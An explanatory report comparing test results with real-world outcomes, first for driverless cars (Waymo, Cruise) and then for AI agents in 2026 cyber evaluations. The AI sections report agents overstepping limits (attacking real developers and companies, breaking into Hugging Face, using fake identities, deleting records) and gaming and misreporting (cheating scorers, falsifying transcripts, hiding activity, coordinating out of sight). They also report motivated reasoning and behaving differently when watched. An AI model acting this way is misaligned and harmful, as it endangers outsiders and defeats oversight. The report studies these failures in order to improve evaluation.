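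The close agreement is partly luck, since some rows contain only four to six simulations. The simulations also tested 2021 software on fatal crashes in one Arizona suburb, while the road record covers all injuries across five metropolitan areas and many software versions. Still, this is one of the better forecasts of a field result from a staged test in the areas covered so far.

How impressive Waymo's road record is depends on the comparison group, which is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo adjusts for which parts of each city its cars use, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, and the "at least 841 people" that Waymo announced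 in September 2026 it had spared from injury would be about 510.

Newer cars are also safer than older ones, whoever is driving. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re therefore compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of cars built from 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than cars of all ages, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

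Waymo's percentage advantage over human drivers doesn't transfer well between cities. Its injury crash rate was 65% below the human rate in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates were fairly close, at 0.86 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human rate was 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own crash rate would therefore be a better starting point for a forecast in a new city than its percentage advantage. Even that would be risky in a snowy city, because none of these cities gets much snow.

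Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny, putting it in March 2026 at about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today (2026). Waymo replies that the number of crashes matters more than the share of national driving. That is a good answer for injuries, since Waymo has had about 180 injury crashes where over 1,000 would be expected from human drivers. It doesn't work for deaths, which Waymo acknowledges it hasn't driven far enough to compare. Another objection is that some Waymo cars are empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

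### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

The standard calculation comes from RAND, where Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The formula, a version of the rule of three, is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

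Here n is the number of miles, C is the confidence level, and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. For 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −2.996. R is 1 − 0.0000000109, so ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing ln(1 − C) by ln(R) gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo car didn't cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to include the death because the human figure counts all deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

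Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer, because a company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. If the cars were twice as safe, it would take twice as many miles.

The calculation also counts every mile equally, but Waymo's total combines miles from years of software releases, and a new release could be safer or more dangerous than earlier ones. Nobody can drive 275 million miles to check each update before using it, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other kinds of evidence.

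### Failures the tests missed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

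The sequence was rare, and Cruise may never have tested it, but the more basic fault was that the car's software had the wrong model of what had just happened. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape but dangerous when someone is under the car. Many crash tests would miss this fault because they end at the impact. Scanlon and colleagues, for instance, judged severity by the first collision in each simulation, which was reasonable for their purpose but wouldn't show what a car did next.

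Waymo's trouble with school buses involved a much more predictable situation. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one, and federal regulators opened an investigation. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. At least five happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars.

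Waymo more likely modelled stopped school buses wrongly than failed to foresee them, since they are common and the Atlanta car first stopped before going around the bus. The failures after the update suggest that Waymo's checks on the fix also missed something about real bus stops. These failures need not appear in Waymo's crash statistics, because passing a stopped bus is dangerous but injures no one if no child happens to be crossing.

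The third kind of failure came from people who obstructed the car on purpose. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless Waymo or Cruise car stopped it until someone removed the cone. In 2024, men stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside, and the car waited. Developers want a car to stop for a person in the road, as it would in a test with a dummy or a cooperative volunteer, but people who know it will always stop can use this to keep it from moving. Making the car push forward would discourage them, but it would also endanger pedestrians who weren't trying to obstruct anyone.

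Crash rates capture little of this behaviour either, because a stationary car seldom injures anybody. A city deciding whether to allow more driverless cars would also want to know how often they block streets or strand passengers.

### Why approval rules combine several kinds of evidence

In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that a system drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison, which includes both competent and incompetent drivers.

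The rules also require the manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After approval, it must keep monitoring the cars and report serious incidents, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The cars must record data that investigators can use.

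According to one of the negotiation reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The European Union had already given a reason in its own approval rules, where it described driverless systems as too complex for tests to be enough without documentation from the manufacturer.

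A fixed track test would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer could pass it with a system that fails in the dark, as emergency braking shows. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage, but its results are reliable only if it models the world accurately. Road trials involve real people, though a short trial may never include a crash like the one in San Francisco. An audit can check whether a company looks for such problems, but a company with good procedures can still release bad software.

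These methods help most when each can catch failures the others miss. If engineers build both the simulator and the track tests around buses that stop in the same simple way, passing both provides little more evidence than passing one. The UN rules try to address part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible.

Monitoring catches problems that nobody anticipated, but only after the cars are among the public, which is one reason companies usually start with a few cars in a small area. Monitoring also depends on who reports the problems. Cruise later admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. In Austin, the evidence came from the school district's own bus cameras.

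## What happened when tests reached real people and systems?

Road trials deliberately put unfinished driving systems among the public. In the summer of 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that tests of attacking agents had unintentionally reached real people or companies. Nobody could step in immediately during those tests.

### AISI's July test

On 25 July 2026, AISI began a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. In each run, an agent had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the model providers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

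On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team found that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's limits, across 10 runs.

In the worst sequence, the agent looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. After someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several cases came close because the outcome depended on alert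 people rather than a technical barrier.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

AISI reports that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's. If the runs were independent, the plausible range for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's run used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Some of the ten runs might therefore have stayed within the limits if an earlier run had.

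The 21% is also a poor forecast for ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to attack something, removed the safeguards and given them internet access, and few customers do all three. The risk in ordinary use may still matter, because people use these models so much. If one session in 100,000 resembled AISI's conditions and a fifth of those had the same outcome, ten million sessions would produce 20 incidents. Nobody knows what share of sessions actually resemble those conditions, so this calculation is only an illustration.

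AISI believes the agents did all this to finish the task it had set them. The task was hard, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed. The prompt named the networks to attack and put several other systems off limits, but it didn't say what agents could do on the internet. AISI hadn't been sure that models trained to behave well needed to be told this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI's technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor.

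AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the runs, so three days passed before a general security alarm detected the traffic, and the delay made things worse. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and was too slow to reconsider. It has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

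### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two weeks earlier, a much larger group of agents had broken into Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must capture a flag using only that weakness. OpenAI later let two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spend six days on its premises.

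*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack began. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal repository, and some noticed traces of the others there. On 8 July they began using the repository as a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

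Many of the agents had started looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, which they hadn't intended. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held off submitting it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts. They spent days trying to deceive this check, but OpenAI hadn't implemented it, so they could have received full marks immediately.

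They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login details exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for unknown reasons. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

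Testing agents one at a time would have given little warning of this. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents that OpenAI started took part in the attack. But among the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to learn something for the others, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do.

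OpenAI had other warnings. On 26 June, an agent had gained administrator access to the same repository, and agents were already leaving each other messages there. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the repository with a clean copy and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents were communicating again within a day.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it made errors that they didn't catch for some time. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had created false records of commands while practising how to fool the scorer. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agents' own messages support the broad sequence of events, so these problems are more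 likely to affect the details.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth, from January 2026, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

An outside company had built all four tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real one. The model broke into the real company's systems, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model broke into other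 people's accounts and stopped once it identified the accounts as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

OpenAI reports an accident much like the one with Opus 4.7. In a test by Irregular, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive actions in the real world.

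Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. It now thinks it was wrong to rely on what the models said they believed. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In replays, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue.

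Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had given a model both mixed signs of whether its environment was real and a cyber task with no permitted solution, so Anthropic built one that did. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's rate was about four times its rate in AISI's runs, but the two tests counted different things. Anthropic's test also used an automated auditor that actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so 82% is probably a better guide to what the model can be pushed to do than to how often it would do it.

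### What the scores measured

In all these tests, an agent succeeded by bringing back a flag, and the testers assumed it would need the intended skill to get one. If 35% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, an agent that follows the rules can't score above 65%, but one that cheats might not lose any points on those tasks. A score of 80% would therefore prove cheating, but an agent could score 50% either by solving 50% of the tasks properly or by solving 30% and calculating the flag for another 20%.

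This problem extends well beyond ExploitGym. AISI reported on 21 July, four days before its own incident began, that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can read transcripts to see how an agent got its answer, but the agents at OpenAI were already learning to falsify their transcripts.

Whether an unintended route should count depends on what the score is meant to predict. A company choosing an agent to check for one kind of weakness needs to know whether it can do that job. Someone forecasting criminal attacks should also care about other routes, since a criminal can use any that works. The incidents provide accidental field results for such forecasts. Mythos 5 got into a real company's database, and according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models in Anthropic's first three cases used basic methods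 such as exploiting weak passwords. But Mythos 5 failed against a maintainer who was paying attention. This pattern fits the results from ranges, where agents did best against passive targets, but there are too few cases to calculate a success rate.

### Realism and containment

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, still wants tests to come "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that he and others think some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. They have a point. AISI saw Mythos 5 lie to a maintainer only because the model could contact one.

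But that maintainer hadn't agreed to take part, unlike the university that let ARTEMIS attack its network. People who meet a test agent on the open internet don't know there is a test. Security companies have isolated their sandboxes for decades to protect people outside the test from malware.

Limiting agents to one connection can also fail to contain them. OpenAI's agents were supposed to use the software repository only to install packages, but it also let them post messages and reach the internet. Testers who allow a service for one purpose have to consider what else an agent could do with it.

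AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it could then resume most of its evaluation work. Its staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. As a result, an agent no longer automatically has a human attacker's freedom to download any tool or contact anyone online. If a model scores lower under the new controls than an earlier one did with open access, the controls may be the reason.

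AISI is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. This makes capability scores easier to interpret, but it rules out impossible tasks, which seem to have encouraged the worst behaviour, and real users will sometimes ask for things that can't be done. Anthropic, by contrast, has added a deliberately unsolvable task to its pre-release tests to see what a model does when it can't succeed honestly.

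OpenAI plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and aims to alert safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. In the Hugging Face attack, more than 11 hours passed between the first successful break-in method and when an agent could run its own code on the servers, so an alert that fast would have left time to intervene. OpenAI also said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and what it expects of those testers on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test.

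All of this depends on the monitor correctly identifying the behaviour it reviews. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. But a separate system that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the same system flagged about half of the actions.

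## Does a model behave the same when it can tell it is being tested?

Mythos 5 treated the real internet as simulated, but evaluators more often worry that a model will correctly recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested, whether or not that belief is correct. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that evaluation awareness compromises the conclusions people draw from tests unless testers address it. The remedies it covers are making tests more like ordinary use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and suppressing the awareness itself.

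The agents in AISI's July test knew they were in a test because they had been told in their instructions that they were in a hacking competition. But they could be wrong about whether the people and systems they met were part of the competition, and about whether anyone was judging their conduct as well as their skill. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more than it would in real life, while one that thinks its conduct is being judged may attack less.

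### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell it is being tested is to ask it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical study of the incident. They put models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and then asked what the challenges were for. Mythos 5 answered 45% of the time that the purpose was at least partly to test its alignment (whether it acts as intended), but it raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The question may have given Mythos 5 the idea, or it may have had the idea earlier without writing it down.

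Answers also depend on who the model thinks will read them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about one of its incidents, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told no outside observer would see its answer. A model that called everything a test would get a perfect score on this measure, so testers need to ask the same question about real use.

Reading the model's reasoning avoids suggesting to it that it is being tested, but misses anything the model doesn't write down. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it released Mythos 5. Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

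Written reasoning is also hard to score for test awareness. A model may raise the possibility of a simulation, reject it and return to it an hour later, and many of AISI's transcripts contain both statements that a website is real and statements that it is fake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester that often rolls a conversation back when the model shows signs of suspecting a test, so the finished transcript may contain less suspicion than the model showed.

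Only the third method, comparing a model's behaviour with and without the cues, measures whether awareness changes what the model does. But a cue usually carries other information too. Telling a model that a database is real also tells it that deleting the database would hurt someone, so a model that then holds back may be doing so to avoid the harm. Testers also can't remove cues they haven't noticed.

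### Recognising a test and acting on it

A high recognition rate doesn't by itself show that a test result is wrong. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of runs, and misbehaves at rate h₁ when it does and h₀ when it doesn't. The test will then show:

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀

If a model never suspects a test in ordinary use, the test result understates its misbehaviour rate by a × (h₀ − h₁), where a is the share of tests it recognises, h₀ is its misbehaviour rate when unaware of a test, and h₁ is its rate when aware. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time in both cases gets an accurate score even if it recognises 90% of tests. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time when unaware and never when aware would score 1% if it recognised 90% of tests, and 8% if it recognised 20%.

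Testers can't find h₀ and h₁ just by sorting transcripts into aware and unaware ones. The scenarios that look most artificial might also offer the least temptation, and the model would then behave well in them for both reasons.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at telling when it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers concluded that the resulting good behaviour wasn't malicious, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching. That may be right, but if the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching, the test will overstate its real-world safety whatever the motive.

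A model that knows it is being tested is most likely to mislead evaluators when the test finds no misbehavior. AISI tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage AI safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

### Replaying the July incident

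In August, AISI still didn't know to what extent the agent that attacked a real software maintainer had believed the situation was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI published its findings on 23 October in the blog post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which accompanied the technical study.

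The replays relied on the software that replaces an agent's record with a summary when it grows too long for the model to take in, so that the model can continue from there. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. In some, they told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real person outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have real consequences. In others, they told it that the attack wouldn't even lead to the flag. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet.

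With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so its true rate under those conditions is probably at least 89%. "Continued" includes preparing, attempting or completing an attack.

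A direct order had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 31%. The order appeared in the model's own working notes, where operators wouldn't normally put one, and Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model ever ignored it. But the drop from 25 runs to 3 shows that Mythos 5 was reading the edited notes and could change course, even though it didn't do so on learning that its target was real.

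This makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked simply because it mistook the maintainer for a simulation. Its stated reasons for that belief were also often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026.

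Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made them quicker to spot bad arguments for the wrong answer than bad arguments for the right one. However, Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack went on. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to judge the new evidence in those 25 runs. In 18 runs, it found that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one did it find that the evidence pointed towards a link.

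The replays started partway through an attack, after Mythos 5 had already posted a booby-trapped bug report on the maintainer's project, which could be a major limitation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The same 16 clarifications might therefore have worked better at the start of the task.

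Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Of seven models in the main comparison, six often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

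### Why newer Claude models attacked less

In each of the 100 simulated challenges, the model had an authorised target and a record of failed attempts to break into it, but it could target outsiders such as software maintainers instead. The first column of figures shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The second shows how often it correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

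| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Before these results, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, based on pre-release tests. In AISI's challenges, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The true difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more if it could have continued.

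The newer Claude models clearly attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. AISI therefore can't tell whether they had become better behaved or better at spotting such tests. Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the rule of three would put the upper bound on its attack rate at about 1% after 300 runs, if the runs were independent. But that bound applies to AISI's challenges, where the model often had reason to suspect a test of its conduct, and it could be much too low in situations that don't arouse suspicion.

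By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. The model usually recognised that the responses were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack real people. GPT-5.5 never went through with an attack, but this isn't clear evidence of restraint because, in its reasoning, it mostly cited practical obstacles.

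Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's analysis, examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits. XenoSpectrum reports that, in the eight runs other than the one with the attack on the maintainer, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six and tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers in five. Anthropic considered the attack on the maintainer about as serious as the earlier incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, but thought it departed somewhat less from the task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

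Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models did much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI says awareness of the test could explain the improvement.

Anthropic found some direct evidence for the training explanation in its September investigation of its own incidents. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of that training. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many ways. But the evaluation was also a test, so the result doesn't rule out AISI's explanation, and both could be partly true.

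Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attacked in AISI's challenges. In Anthropic's replication of the malicious-package incident, however, they took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. How they would treat real targets therefore depends on how often they would mistake them for simulated ones.

### When a model mistakes real use for a test

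OpenAI has measured something close to this error. Järviniemi and colleagues cite its finding that reasoning about being in a simulation appeared in 0.76% of internal traffic. Some of that reasoning may have been correct, since people at an AI company do run simulations.

Even if a model rarely says during real use that it is in a simulation, those false statements can outnumber the true ones, because real use is so much more common than testing. Suppose a model says it is in a simulation in half of its tests and in 0.76% of real sessions, and there are 1,000 real sessions for every test. About 94% of those statements would be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation is not real.

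A model can investigate carefully and still be wrong about whether it is being tested. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and then broke into other people's accounts.

A model can also correctly recognise that a target is real and still attack it. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it broke into was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. So a warning about permission could help more with Opus 4.7 than a warning that the company was real, which it had already recognised.

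Developers could train models to treat a target as real whenever they are unsure. If a model attacks a maintainer it is 90% confident is fictional, there is still a one in ten chance that the person is real. But an overcautious model might refuse to attack practice targets it has permission to attack, and a test would understate its abilities. Mythos 5 did the opposite during the malicious-package incident. Several times, when it saw signs that the internet was real, it noted that its next step would work either way.

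## How accurate are pre-release forecasts of behaviour in use?

One way to stop a model recognising a test is to build the test from real people's past conversations. In deployment simulation, an unreleased model writes new replies to such conversations, and its developer uses the replies to forecast how the model will behave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI announced the results in June 2026.

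The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model grade every reply with it. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
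5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so they scored forecasts for the other three releases. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime and false claims to have finished a task. They took the conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts, attached files and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

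The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts publicly before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the results. The main analysis uses these new forecasts, which the researchers made after release but before seeing the results.

### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

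The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether it got the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of challenging prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

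The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure covers only the 13 large changes. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the prompts in 9. Nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer can't assume 92% accuracy for any particular forecast.

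Much of the gap between the two methods on large changes comes from extremist content. No model failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change for all three releases, and the researchers counted each prediction as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The misses still show a weakness in the challenging prompts, the older of the two methods, because a test that every model passes can't show that one of them has become worse.

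### How often will it happen?

A developer also needs to know how common a behaviour will be. Williams and colleagues measured the error of a forecast as a factor:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of half or twice the actual rate has an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

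| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web-browsing tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. But the simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record.

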